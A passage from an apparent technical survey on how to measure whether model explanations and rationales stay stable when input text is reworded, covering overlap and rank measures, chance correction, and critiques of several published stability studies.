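where the bars mean "number of tokens in". Jaccard also goes by the name intersection over union. Dice is identical to token F1, which combines precision (the share of B that is also in A) and recall (the share of A that is also in B). In the worked example, precision and recall are both 2/3, and so is Dice.

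For any single pair of rationales, each measure determines the other, since Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice). Their averages can still rank two methods differently, because Jaccard gives partial overlap a lower score than Dice does. For example, if one method keeps all the same tokens for one text and none for another, both measures average 0.5. If a second method selects five tokens each time and three of them are shared, its average Dice is higher than the first method's, at 0.6, but its average Jaccard is lower, at 0.43.

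Both measures treat all tokens alike, so losing "is" changes the score as much as losing "superb". They also don't measure whether the selected words form a phrase.

Span-level matching takes phrases into account. It splits each rationale into unbroken runs of tokens, counts two runs as a match if their Jaccard index reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5, and computes F1 over runs instead of tokens. In the worked example, the old rationale is one run of three tokens and the new one is three separate tokens. None of the three has an index above 1/3 with the old run, so span F1 is 0 while token F1 is 2/3. Two runs can also match when one lacks an important token. If the new rationale were "performances are", its index with the old run would be 2/3, and it would count as a full match even though "superb" is gone.

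### Correcting for chance

Two rationales will share some tokens even if a method picks tokens at random. For two random sets of k tokens from a text of n tokens, the expected overlap is k²/n. In the worked example that is 3²/9, or one token, which gives an expected Dice of 2/6 = 1/3. The standard correction subtracts this value and rescales the result so that identical rationales still score 1:

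corrected = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5

The same correction is used in feature selection, where an algorithm picks a model's input variables. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) call such an algorithm unstable if a small change in the data leads to large changes in the chosen subset. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* proposed the index (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)) for two subsets that each contain k of the n variables and share r of them. With r = 2, k = 3 and n = 9, it also gives 0.5.

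Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between annotators, starts from the share of tokens that both masks treat alike, which is 7/9 here. The share expected by chance is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, so kappa is (7/9 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = 0.5. This equals the chance-corrected Dice score. Warrens (2008), in *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*, proves that the two are always equal if the expected value is computed with both rationale lengths held fixed.

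Jaccard is outside the family of measures that Warrens studied. Its expected value for two sets of three tokens drawn at random from nine is 0.23, so correcting for chance lowers the observed 0.5 to 0.35. A corrected Jaccard from one study therefore cannot be compared with a kappa from another.

Without the correction, long rationales look stable. If a method selects a fixed share of the text at random, the expected Dice equals that share, so it is 0.1 for rationales that cover 10 percent of the text and 0.8 for those that cover 80 percent. Suppose one method selects 80 percent of the text and has a Dice of 0.85, while another selects 10 percent and has a Dice of 0.6. After correction, the long rationales score 0.25 and the short ones 0.56.

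The share of tokens that both masks treat alike is also biased towards short rationales. Two random selections of 10 percent agree on 82 percent of tokens, mostly because both leave out most tokens. Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of the same variables and found that only the corrected index stayed near zero at every subset size, while intersection over union rose with subset size.

If both rationales contain the whole text, the correction divides zero by zero. Kuncheva suggests assigning a score of 0 in that case and when both rationales are empty. This rule keeps a select-then-predict model that always selects everything from getting a perfect score.

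The correction assumes that a random rationale is equally likely to include any token, but real methods rarely select function words like "the". The four content words in the example sentence are "plot", "thin", "acting" and "superb". Two unrelated methods that each pick three of these at random would have an average Dice of 0.75, or 0.63 after the correction. The 0.63 comes only from both methods avoiding function words. A stricter baseline would draw its random rationales from the content words.

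### Rationales of different lengths

Kuncheva's index requires two sets of equal size, but kappa doesn't. If the rationales have k₁ and k₂ tokens, the expected overlap is k₁k₂/n. If the new rationale keeps all three original tokens and adds three others from the same nine-token text, Dice is 6/9, its expected value is 4/9, and the corrected score is 0.4. That is the highest score possible for rationales of three and six tokens, because the longer one already contains every token of the shorter one.

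One could instead divide by the largest gain over chance that the two lengths allow. The pair above would then score 1, and adding words would not count as a change. This may suit a doctor who only wants to know whether the original evidence survived a rewording, but not someone who needs the rationale to be short. Reporting precision and recall separately serves both readers. Here recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, so the rationale grew without losing any of its original words.

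Inserted text creates a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose someone appends "I saw it on a Tuesday", and the two rationales share two of three tokens as before, with none in the new sentence. The corrected score over the original nine tokens is 0.5. Filling the old mask with zeros for the six new words raises n to 15 and the score to 0.58. The score rises because both rationales exclude the irrelevant sentence, so two studies that insert different amounts of text are hard to compare unless both restrict the score to the original tokens.

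### Comparing rankings

Set measures can miss a complete change of emphasis when the lists are long. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives an example in which LIME explains a classifier's decision about a short text on dogs and tennis. Replacing "play" with "toy" moved "tennis" from seventh place, with a weight of 0.04, to first place, with a weight of 3.04. If "toy" and "play" are treated as the same word, the two eight-word lists contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1.

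Methods that score every token allow a comparison of the order. If the two lists contain the same n words and there are no ties, the standard measures are

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks, C is the number of word pairs in the same order in both lists, and D is the number in opposite order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

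In the earlier example where "storyline" replaced "plot", the top-two rationales have a Jaccard index of only 1/3 because of a near-tie at the cutoff. For the full rankings, Spearman's ρ is 0.98 and Kendall's τ is 0.94, with one tied pair left out of the τ calculation.

Both measures weight every rank equally, which is a weakness. Burger and colleagues (2023) point out that swapping the two most important words changes the score exactly as much as swapping the two least important ones. In a long review, most words have scores near zero and an almost arbitrary order, which can hide a real change at the top. Neither measure is defined when the lists contain different words, so researchers have to add a penalty for missing words.

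Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for comparing rankings such as search results, which may share only some of their items. It looks at the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth d, it records the share of words in common, a_d. The score is a weighted average of these shares:

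RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) a_d

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value concentrates the weight at the top. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes this effect the wrong way round.

Suppose the original ranking is "superb", "acting", "is", and the new one, after alignment, is "superb", "thin", "acting". The shares at depths 1 to 3 are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. With p = 0.5, their weighted sum is 0.71. However, the sum should continue beyond the end of the lists. If it stopped there, even two identical lists of three words would score only 0.875. The usual remedy is to assume that the last share continues indefinitely, which adds a_k p^k for lists of length k. In this example, it adds 0.08 and raises the score to 0.79.

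The 2024 paper by Burger and colleagues includes this term, but their 2025 paper leaves it out. The omission matters most for high values of p. With p = 0.9, two identical six-word lists would score only 0.47 by the shorter formula. The published scores seem to include the term, since the longer formula reproduces the printed values for one pair of seven-word lists. Anyone who implements the 2025 formula will get much lower scores.

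The 2023 paper sets four requirements for a measure that compares explanations: it should give more weight to top ranks, account for the size of the scores, handle lists with different words, and handle lists of different lengths. The paper says rank-biased overlap meets all four, but the formula uses only ranks, not the size of the scores. If the top two words have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change in the scores can swap them, and with p = 0.5 that swap cuts the overlap from 1 to 0.5. The overlap falls just as much if the top two words have scores of 0.90 and 0.10 and trade them.

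Ties also cause problems for rank measures. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that handling ties properly, instead of ordering tied items arbitrarily, can substantially change the scores from those of the original measure. A mask is an extreme case because all its selected tokens tie for first place. Rank measures are therefore suited to attribution scores but not to masks or quotes from a language model, which call for set measures.

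### Before-and-after measures

Zhang and colleagues, who insert words to disturb the rationales of select-then-predict models, don't rely on a single agreement score. They use several quantities, all averaged over texts whose predicted label stays the same:

| Name in the paper | What the printed formula computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity difference | Share of tokens selected before the change, minus the share selected after it |
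| Gold Rationale F1 | Intersection over union of the rationale and the human marks, before or after the change |
| Attack Capture Rate | Share of the inserted tokens that enter the new rationale |
| Rationale Shift F1 | Share of the old rationale that remains in the new one |

They report the fall in Gold Rationale F1 both in absolute terms and relative to its starting value. They also compute a version of Rationale Shift F1 on only the tokens that people marked.

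Agreement with human marks can stay constant while the rationale changes completely. Suppose people marked "acting is superb" and a model selects only "acting" before an edit and only "superb" after it. Agreement with the marks is 1/3 both times, but the two rationales share no words. Zhang and colleagues introduced their shift measure to detect such cases.

Two of the names don't match their formulas. Gold Rationale F1 is printed as an intersection over union, which is lower than F1 for any partial overlap. For example, an F1 of 0.67 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.5. Rationale Shift F1 is printed as a recall, which is a more serious problem. If a model responds to an edit by selecting the entire nine-token text, recall of a three-token rationale is 1, while F1 would be 0.5. High values of the printed measure could therefore mean that the rationale stayed the same or that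 it grew. The sparsity difference helps to tell these cases apart, so the two measures are best read together.

The sparsity difference can also mislead, because inserted words lengthen the text. If someone adds five tokens to a nine-token text and the model still selects the same three tokens, the share selected falls from 33 to 21 percent, which the measure records as a 12-point drop.

### How much the choice of measure matters

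Burger and colleagues tested in 2025 how far conclusions about stability depend on the measure. One of their examples is a patient's description of heartburn and stomach pain. They replaced one "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked", and compared LIME's word lists before and after. The scores for this one pair were:

| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Jaccard, weighted by LIME's scores | 0.90 |
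| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Jaccard | 0.72 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Spearman's footrule, with or without LIME's scores as weights | 0.50 |
| "Kendall", weighted by LIME's scores | 0.48 |
| "Kendall" | 0.10 |

Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each word has moved, and dividing that sum by its maximum turns it into a similarity. In both lists "heartburn" comes first, with at least three times the weight of the next word. Most readers would conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the same word both times, so 0.75 is a much more reasonable score than 0.10.

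The main experiment used a DistilBERT classifier on two datasets, gender-bias tweets averaging 11 words and symptom descriptions averaging 29. A search program replaced one word at a time with a close neighbour, keeping the predicted class and choosing the replacement that most lowered the similarity of LIME's lists. An attack succeeded if that similarity fell below a threshold. The researchers planned batches of 50 texts for each of nine measures and four thresholds. They left out film reviews, which would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

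With a 50 percent threshold, the attack success rate on the tweets was 100 percent under "Kendall", 88 percent under Jaccard and 83 percent under the footrule, but only 7 to 40 percent under rank-biased overlap, depending on p. LIME would therefore look highly unstable under Jaccard but robust under rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9.

A threshold of 50 percent represents different amounts of change on different scales. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard index of 0.5 means that a third of the words differ. For rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5, the threshold effectively tests only whether the top words match. The score can't exceed 0.5 if they differ, and it can't fall below about 0.69 if they match, even when the lists share nothing else. Because no score can fall between these values, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 percent left the success rate at 40 percent for tweets and 24 percent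 for symptoms.

The 40 percent success rate therefore means that replacing a few words changed what LIME ranked as most important in about two out of five tweets. This is a substantial finding, and it is easier to interpret than any of the other success rates.

The measure also affects the quality of the changed texts, because the search continues until the score is low enough. In the 2024 paper, successful attacks on tweets at the 50 percent threshold replaced 7 percent of the words for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5, 22 percent for Jaccard and 25 percent for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9. In one symptom description, a single replacement, "agony relievers" for "pain relievers", was enough for a threshold of 60 percent. At 50 percent, the text also contained "they don't seem to assistance much", and at 30 percent the search had made seven replacements. A less sensitive measure can therefore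 lead the search to texts that no longer pass the validity checks.

### What the printed Kendall formula counts

The extreme results for "Kendall" have a simple explanation. Burger and colleagues describe the measure as the number of pairwise inversions, meaning pairs of words whose order differs between the lists. The formula they print is

Σ 1[A[i] ≠ B[i]] + | |A| − |B| |

where A[i] is the word at rank i in the original list, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words. It doesn't compare pairs at all.

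The printed formula can differ greatly from the real Kendall's τ. If the last of six words moves to the top and the others keep their order, every rank has a new word, so the formula gives a similarity of 0. Only 5 of the 15 pairs of words change order, so τ is 0.33. Swapping the top two words leaves four of the six ranks unchanged, so the formula gives 0.67, while τ is 0.87.

The published numbers suggest that this is more than a misprint. Burger and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that the largest possible distance is the length of the longer list, which is true for ranks but not for pairs. A companion paper, Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, prints two complete lists for a patient who wrote about feeling sick and having a rash:

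| Rank | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The paper gives a "Kendall" similarity of 0, which follows from the printed formula because the two lists differ at all seven ranks. However, the lists share four words, and only one of the six pairs these words form, "rash" and "body", has changed order. Kendall's τ for the shared words is 0.67. If each replacement is treated as the word it replaced, 5 of the 21 pairs are in the opposite order and τ is 0.52.

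The success rates near 100 percent therefore don't apply to Kendall's τ. The papers conclude that Kendall's τ is unsuitable for this kind of test, but they have shown this only for the count of mismatched ranks. Kendall's τ might still perform poorly, because it gives no extra weight to the top words.

Burger and colleagues attribute the high rates to LIME's randomness. This is plausible because a count of mismatched ranks rises even when only unimportant words change order. In the 2023 paper, they ran LIME on unchanged texts with different numbers of random samples and compared the results with those for the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84 percent for symptoms, 82 percent for tweets and 71.5 percent for film reviews. These figures combine the effect of sample size with ordinary random variation, so they are only a rough guide to how similar two runs with the same settings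 would be.

A stability score needs a repeat-run baseline, which is the agreement between two rationales for the same unchanged text. If that baseline is 0.72, a score of 0.70 after rewording is little evidence of instability. If the baseline is 1, as it is for a method without randomness, the same score means that the rewording changed the rationale. The baseline has to use the same measure as the score, since a measure that is sensitive to rewording may be just as sensitive to noise.

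### Giving credit for synonyms

In the rash example, the search replaced "worried" with "alarmed", "sick" with "sickly" and "really" with "real". All three new words appear in the reworded list, but string matching treats them as unrelated to the old ones. The Jaccard index is therefore 4/10, although the reworded list contains a counterpart for every word in the original list.

Burger and colleagues address this with synonymy weighting. A function Syn gives each original word and its replacement a similarity between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical words. The weighted Jaccard index is

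J_W = Σ Syn(a, M(a)) / |A ∪ B|

where the sum runs over the words a in the original list and M(a) is the word that took a's place. The main experiments calculate Syn from GloVe word vectors, which represent words by the company they keep in a large collection of tweets.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded at the 50 percent threshold before and after the weighting:

| Measure | Tweets, before | Tweets, after | Symptoms, before | Symptoms, after |
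|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" (mismatched ranks) | 100 | 86 | 100 | 96 |
| Jaccard | 88 | 0 | 98 | 8 |
| Spearman's footrule | 83 | 2 | 92 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 28 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Almost all the apparent instability under Jaccard and the footrule disappeared. Much of what those measures had counted as a change in the explanation was the researchers' own change to the text. The success rate for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 didn't change, which suggests that in those cases the new top-ranked word was not just a synonym of the old one.

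The size of the drop depends partly on the formulas. For the footrule, a word missing from the new list adds half the list's length to the distance. In the rash example, the four shared words moved 5 places in total, while the three replaced words added 3.5 each, or 10.5 of the total distance of 15.5. After the weighting, a replaced word that keeps its rank adds nothing, however poor the synonym. For "Kendall", the weighting helps only if the replacement stays at exactly the same rank, which partly explains why those rates barely fell.

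The source of the synonyms also matters. Burger repeated the analysis with fastText, another set of word vectors, and with WordNet, which counts two words as either synonyms or not. Averaged over the four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate on tweets fell from 54 percent to 1 percent with GloVe and 2 percent with fastText, but only to 34 percent with WordNet. On the symptom descriptions it fell from 64 percent to 8, 7 and 28 percent. The drop is probably smaller with WordNet because many of the replacements aren't synonyms there. Word vectors count even loosely related words as partly similar, so some of the larger drop may come from treating bad replacements as partial matches.

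The weighting was also applied only after the attacks had finished, because repeating the searches would have taken over a month of computing. The searches were designed to lower the unweighted measure, so a success rate of 0 for weighted Jaccard doesn't show that a search designed to lower the weighted measure would fail.

For a rationale study, alignment solves the same problem more directly. The printed formula for weighted Jaccard still counts "worried" and "alarmed" as two separate words in the denominator. In the rash example it gives 0.64, and even perfect synonyms would raise it only to 0.7. Burger suggests subtracting one from the denominator for each matched pair, which would allow a score of 1. If every valid replacement then counts as a perfect synonym, the result is the Jaccard index after alignment. Partial credit would make a rationale look unstable because the researcher chose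 a distant synonym, even if the method selected the right word every time. Researchers should decide whether "alarmed" is an acceptable replacement for "worried" before they compare the rationales, because that is a question about the changed text.

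## What happens to rationales under ordinary rewording

In the most direct test of ordinary rewording, Zheng and colleagues replaced one word at a time in film-review sentences and recorded which words two select-then-predict models selected before and after each replacement. Among pairs where the model's prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 33.5 percent of cases for one model and 22.6 percent for the other.

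### One replaced word

Both models rate SST sentences on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The continuous model uses the stretched variables of Bastings and colleagues, and the policy-gradient model follows the original design of Lei and colleagues. The continuous model selected 24.9 percent of the words in the test set and got 47.3 percent of the ratings right. The policy-gradient model selected 23.1 percent and got 43.3 percent right.

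Most of the changes were small:

| Words that entered or left the rationale | Continuous | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| 1 | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 0.1% |

In a 20-word sentence, either model would select about five words. Losing one of them gives a Jaccard index of 0.8, and gaining one gives 0.83. If every sentence were this long and every changed rationale differed by one word, the average index would be about 0.92 for the continuous model and 0.96 for the policy-gradient model. The same results could therefore be reported as a third of the rationales changing or as an average overlap above 0.9.

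The models differ more in where the changes occurred. Only 29.6 percent of the continuous model's changes were at the replaced word, compared with 78.3 percent of the policy-gradient model's. Combining these shares with the counts above gives a rough number of changes per 100 replacements:

| Changes per 100 replacements | Continuous | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| At the replaced word | 13 | 19 |
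| At other words | 30 | 5 |

A change in the rationale at the replaced word may be reasonable, since "solid" is fainter praise than "strong". A change at another word is harder to justify, because that word is unchanged and the sentence means nearly the same thing. The continuous model made about six times as many changes at other words, often five or more words away from the replacement.

Part of this gap may come from how Zheng and colleagues counted changes. They treated every mask value above zero as selected, so in the continuous model, a word whose value went from 0 to 0.3 counted as a full change. The policy-gradient model has no intermediate values.

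Very few sentences had rationales that changed under most of the word replacements, so the changes were not limited to a few fragile sentences. Within sentences, the changes were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. Their distance from the replaced word hardly grew with sentence length, which suggests that the selectors rely mainly on nearby words.

Bad grammar could cause some of the instability. Zheng and colleagues print 14 examples of replacements that changed a rationale, and four of them break subject-verb agreement, as in "This road movie give you emotional whiplash". The examples may not be typical, but repeating the count without ungrammatical sentences would be an easy way to check.

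### Parts of speech and the user study

The policy-gradient model's changes affected some parts of speech more than others:

| Part of speech | Share of all words | Share of rationale words | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 19.2% | 33.6% | 42.7% |
| Verbs | 14.3% | 16.6% | 30.2% |
| Adjectives | 10.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| Adverbs | 5.8% | 12.9% | 2.4% |

Verbs' share of the changes is almost twice their share of the rationales, while adjectives and adverbs make up a smaller share of the changes than of the rationales. Zheng and colleagues suggest that adjectives and adverbs are more stable because they carry most of the sentiment. That is plausible for adjectives, but the figure for adverbs is partly a result of the method, because the program replaced only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and most of this model's changes were at the replaced word. The continuous model was also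 unstable on words such as determiners and prepositions, which reveal little about whether a film is good.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to predict the changes. Graduate students with a background in machine learning first saw ten real examples of a model's rationales before and after a replacement. They then answered 20 questions. Each question showed a pair of sentences, such as one in which "strong performance" became "solid performance", with two possible sets of highlighted words. The student had to pick the set the model had selected.

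The students chose correctly 45 times out of 80. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in six, so the result is consistent with guessing. Some students gave reasons based on grammar or unusual word use, and one comment mentioned "lots of guessing". Ten examples are not much to learn from, and the study had no comparison task, such as predicting the rationale for an unchanged sentence. The study shows that these changes are hard to predict after a short introduction, but longer experience with a model might help.

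### What the small models limit

Each model had about 7.3 million parameters and took around 15 minutes to train on a laptop. Their designs date from 2016 and 2019, and both gave the wrong rating for more than half of the test sentences. A selector built on a large pretrained language model handles synonyms much better, so its selections might change less when a word is replaced with a synonym.

The results also come from only one trained model of each kind. Zheng and colleagues trained seven policy-gradient models, but with different length penalties, and kept the one whose selection rate was closest to the continuous model's. Policy-gradient training varies a lot between random seeds, so another run with the same settings could give a figure quite different from 22.6 percent. The paper also offers only weak support for its suggestion that more accurate models may be less interpretable,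 because it compares just two models, which differ in design as well as accuracy.

### The Explanation Stability Score

Sakib and colleagues studied ordinary classifiers instead. They used SHAP to score the tokens of film reviews, then replaced words with WordNet synonyms with a probability of 20 percent and scored the new texts. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP vectors of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The scores on the test data were:

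| Model | SST-2, original | SST-2, reworded | IMDB, original | IMDB, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 0.1493 | 0.1342 |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 0.1893 | 0.1698 |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0053 | 0.0117 | 0.0099 |

Every score fell by 10 to 15 percent. For BERT on SST-2, a t-test on 200 samples gave p = 0.021, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But each text belongs to many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the paper doesn't explain how the test accounts for this. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to rewording, but their figures don't support this. DistilBERT's scores fell by 13 and 15 percent, and a score as low as 0.006 can fall only slightly in absolute terms.

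The larger problem is that the score compares the original reviews with each other and the reworded reviews with each other, but never compares a review with its own rewording. Suppose SHAP gives "superb" a score of 0.6 and the other word 0.2 in both "Superb acting" and "Superb music". If the comparison matches tokens by word, the two reviews share "superb" and their similarity is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If "excellent" then replaces "superb" in the first review only, and all the SHAP scores stay the same, the reviews no longer share a word. Their similarity falls to 0 even though neither explanation has changed.

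The score can also stay the same when the explanations change. If the comparison matches tokens by position, the two original reviews have a similarity of 1. If a rewording then swaps the scores in both reviews, so that the first word gets 0.2 and the second 0.6, the similarity is still 1, although both explanations now emphasize a different word. Sakib and colleagues don't say whether they match tokens by word, by position or in some other way, so it is unclear which of these errors affects their results.

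A paired version would compare each text with its own rewording:

paired score = (1/N) Σ cos( S(x), a(S(x′)) )

Here S(x) is the vector of SHAP scores for text x, x′ is the reworded text, and *a* is the alignment that puts the new scores in the order of the original tokens. The sum runs over the N pairs whose predicted label stays the same. In the first example above, the review that changed from "superb" to "excellent" would score 1. In the second, each review would score (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6)/0.40 = 0.6.

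The paired score also needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same text, because SHAP estimates its values by sampling. Sakib and colleagues allowed 100 evaluations of the classifier per text, which is few for long reviews. They also checked the SHAP scores by masking the five highest-ranked features. By their formula, this lowered average confidence on the SST-2 test data by only 0.02 for BERT and 0.0025 for RoBERTa. With drops this small, much of the variation in the scores may be noise.

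Even a paired score would measure attributions rather than rationales. In the earlier example where "storyline" replaced "plot", the score vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, but the sets of top two words have a Jaccard index of 1/3. A study of rationales would also need to turn the scores into masks and report how well the masks agree.

### Paired tests on larger models

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared each text with edited versions of it. They scored words by occlusion and recorded how often the most important word changed. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and four language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They applied six kinds of edit at three strengths to 200 texts from each of three datasets, which gave 64,800 comparisons across the six models.

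The top word changed in 47 percent of comparisons for BERT and RoBERTa, an average of 12.5 percent for the language models, and 8.3 percent for the largest of them. Nearly all the changes came from edits that damage the text, such as deleting or shuffling words. Synonym replacement and back-translation (translating into German and back) changed the top word in only about 3 percent of comparisons for BERT and RoBERTa and 2 percent for the language models. Taken at face value, these results suggest that ordinary rewording hardly ever changes the top word.

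The low rates and the large gap between the models are both open to doubt. The published formula compares the position of the top word, so it should count a change whenever back-translation moves that word. A rate of 2 or 3 percent therefore suggests that many back-translations were almost identical to the originals. At its lowest strength, synonym replacement changed 5 percent of the words, rounded down, so it left texts of fewer than 20 words unchanged.

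The paper also doesn't state whether anyone trained BERT and RoBERTa for these tasks. On all three datasets, RoBERTa's label stayed the same after the edit in 100 percent of comparisons (to three decimal places), even though some edits deleted a fifth of the characters. An untrained classifier that gives almost every text the same label would produce this result, and its importance scores would be close to meaningless.

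Tied scores could instead explain the language models' low rates. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, every word scores zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues break ties by choosing the leftmost word, so the first word of the text would rank highest before and after rewording and count as a stable explanation. They checked that the gap remains when the predicted label doesn't change, but that doesn't rule out ties. Reporting how often ties occurred would settle this.

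### Changing the prompt instead of the text

For self-explanations, researchers have mostly varied the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked language models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues, and to score how much each field or word had contributed to the answer. The study used ten datasets, three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and three prompts. One prompt only described the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included ten solved examples with explanations.

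The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare the field rankings from each pair of prompts. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, so about 80 percent of field pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. Claude and Llama often scored between 0 and 0.5, where 0 means no correlation. Rankings of individual words gave similar results. Even within a single prompt type, ranking the fields directly and ranking them by the average score of their words often gave almost unrelated orders.

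Randomness in the output probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement. Teofili and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and repeated every experiment five times. Their averages varied by less than 5 percent between runs. But individual rankings can change while the average stays the same, so this doesn't measure how much rankings differ when the same prompt is repeated. The comparison also seems to include records for which two prompts produced different answers, and explanations of different answers can reasonably differ.

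Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested something closer to an extractive rationale. They asked three models to classify a text from the point of view of a given person, such as a 25-year-old white man, and to list the words behind the label. They converted each list into a mask and measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The texts included 263 film-review sentences and 500 social media posts, some of them hateful or offensive:

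| Model | Film reviews, labels | Film reviews, rationales | Social media posts, rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.68 |

The ranges cover seven kinds of persona, such as those that differ in age or religion. On the film reviews, all three models agreed more on the label than on the words. Some of the disagreement about words may be random, because the models ran with their default settings and the paper gives no agreement figure for repeated runs of the same prompt. Qwen3's results on the posts suggest this, since its rationale agreement was nearly the same for every kind of persona, while its label agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.66.

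A model's stated reasoning can differ a lot between repeated runs even when its answer doesn't. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), language models checked whether texts followed instructions. Their verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time across repeated trials, but their stated reasoning was much less consistent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the related criticism that many evaluations of self-explanations change the input without separately measuring how sensitive the explanation is to the prompt.

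A complete test would therefore need three comparisons:

| Comparison | Text | Prompt | Possible causes of low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Same | Same | Randomness |
| Changed prompt | Same | Changed | Randomness or the new instructions |
| Reworded text | Changed | Same | Randomness or the new wording |

Changing the prompt leaves the input text the same, so the rationales can be compared without alignment and the correct label can't change. But a new prompt may legitimately call for a different rationale. If it includes solved examples that show what kind of evidence the user wants, a model that follows them should select different words. A valid paraphrase of the input gives the model no such reason, so low agreement between prompts is weaker evidence of a fault than low agreement between paraphrases. Neither measurement can replace the other. For example, a model might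 select the same words under every prompt and still switch to different evidence when "plot" becomes "storyline".

### Quoted evidence after a paraphrase

No published study appears to test directly whether the spans quoted by 2025 and 2026 language models survive a paraphrase of the input. Several studies come close, but each leaves out part of the test.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 for the most important words in a review, then masked those words and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. Replacing three words that GPT-4o named when asked directly changed its label for 81 percent of SST-2 sentences but only 44 percent of the much longer IMDB reviews. The selected words clearly matter in short texts, but the study doesn't test whether the model would select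 them again after a rewording. Tan and colleagues suggest asking several times at a higher temperature and weighting each word by how often the model names it. The same procedure would provide a baseline for how much the selection varies between runs on unchanged text.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) measures how accurately GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 quote evidence from unchanged documents. *RobustExplain* (2026) compares explanations before and after a change, and computes a Jaccard index for their key terms. But those explanations are free text about why a system recommended a product, and the change is to the user's history.

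Research on self-consistency tests whether a model's *answer* stays the same when the input changes. Le and colleagues found that language models often give a different answer after weak changes to the input, so a study of quotes might have to drop many pairs of inputs because their answers differ.

The missing experiment would need only 3,000 requests for 1,000 texts. For each text, a researcher would use the same prompt to ask the model for its label and evidence three times, twice with the original wording to get a repeat-run baseline and once with a checked paraphrase.

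## What happens when the worst change is searched for

A rationale that survives almost every rewording can still fail on one of them. To find such cases, researchers search the allowed changes for the one that moves the rationale most while the prediction holds. For a text x, they are looking for

worst-case stability = min agr( z(x), a(z(x′)) )

where the minimum runs over every changed text x′ that passes the validity checks.

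Average stability over random rewordings describes what readers of ordinary reviews will see. The worst case matters when the writer of a text would gain from a misleading explanation. For example, a spammer who can't get past a filter might still word a message so that the filter's highlighted reasons look silly enough for a moderator to overrule the filter.

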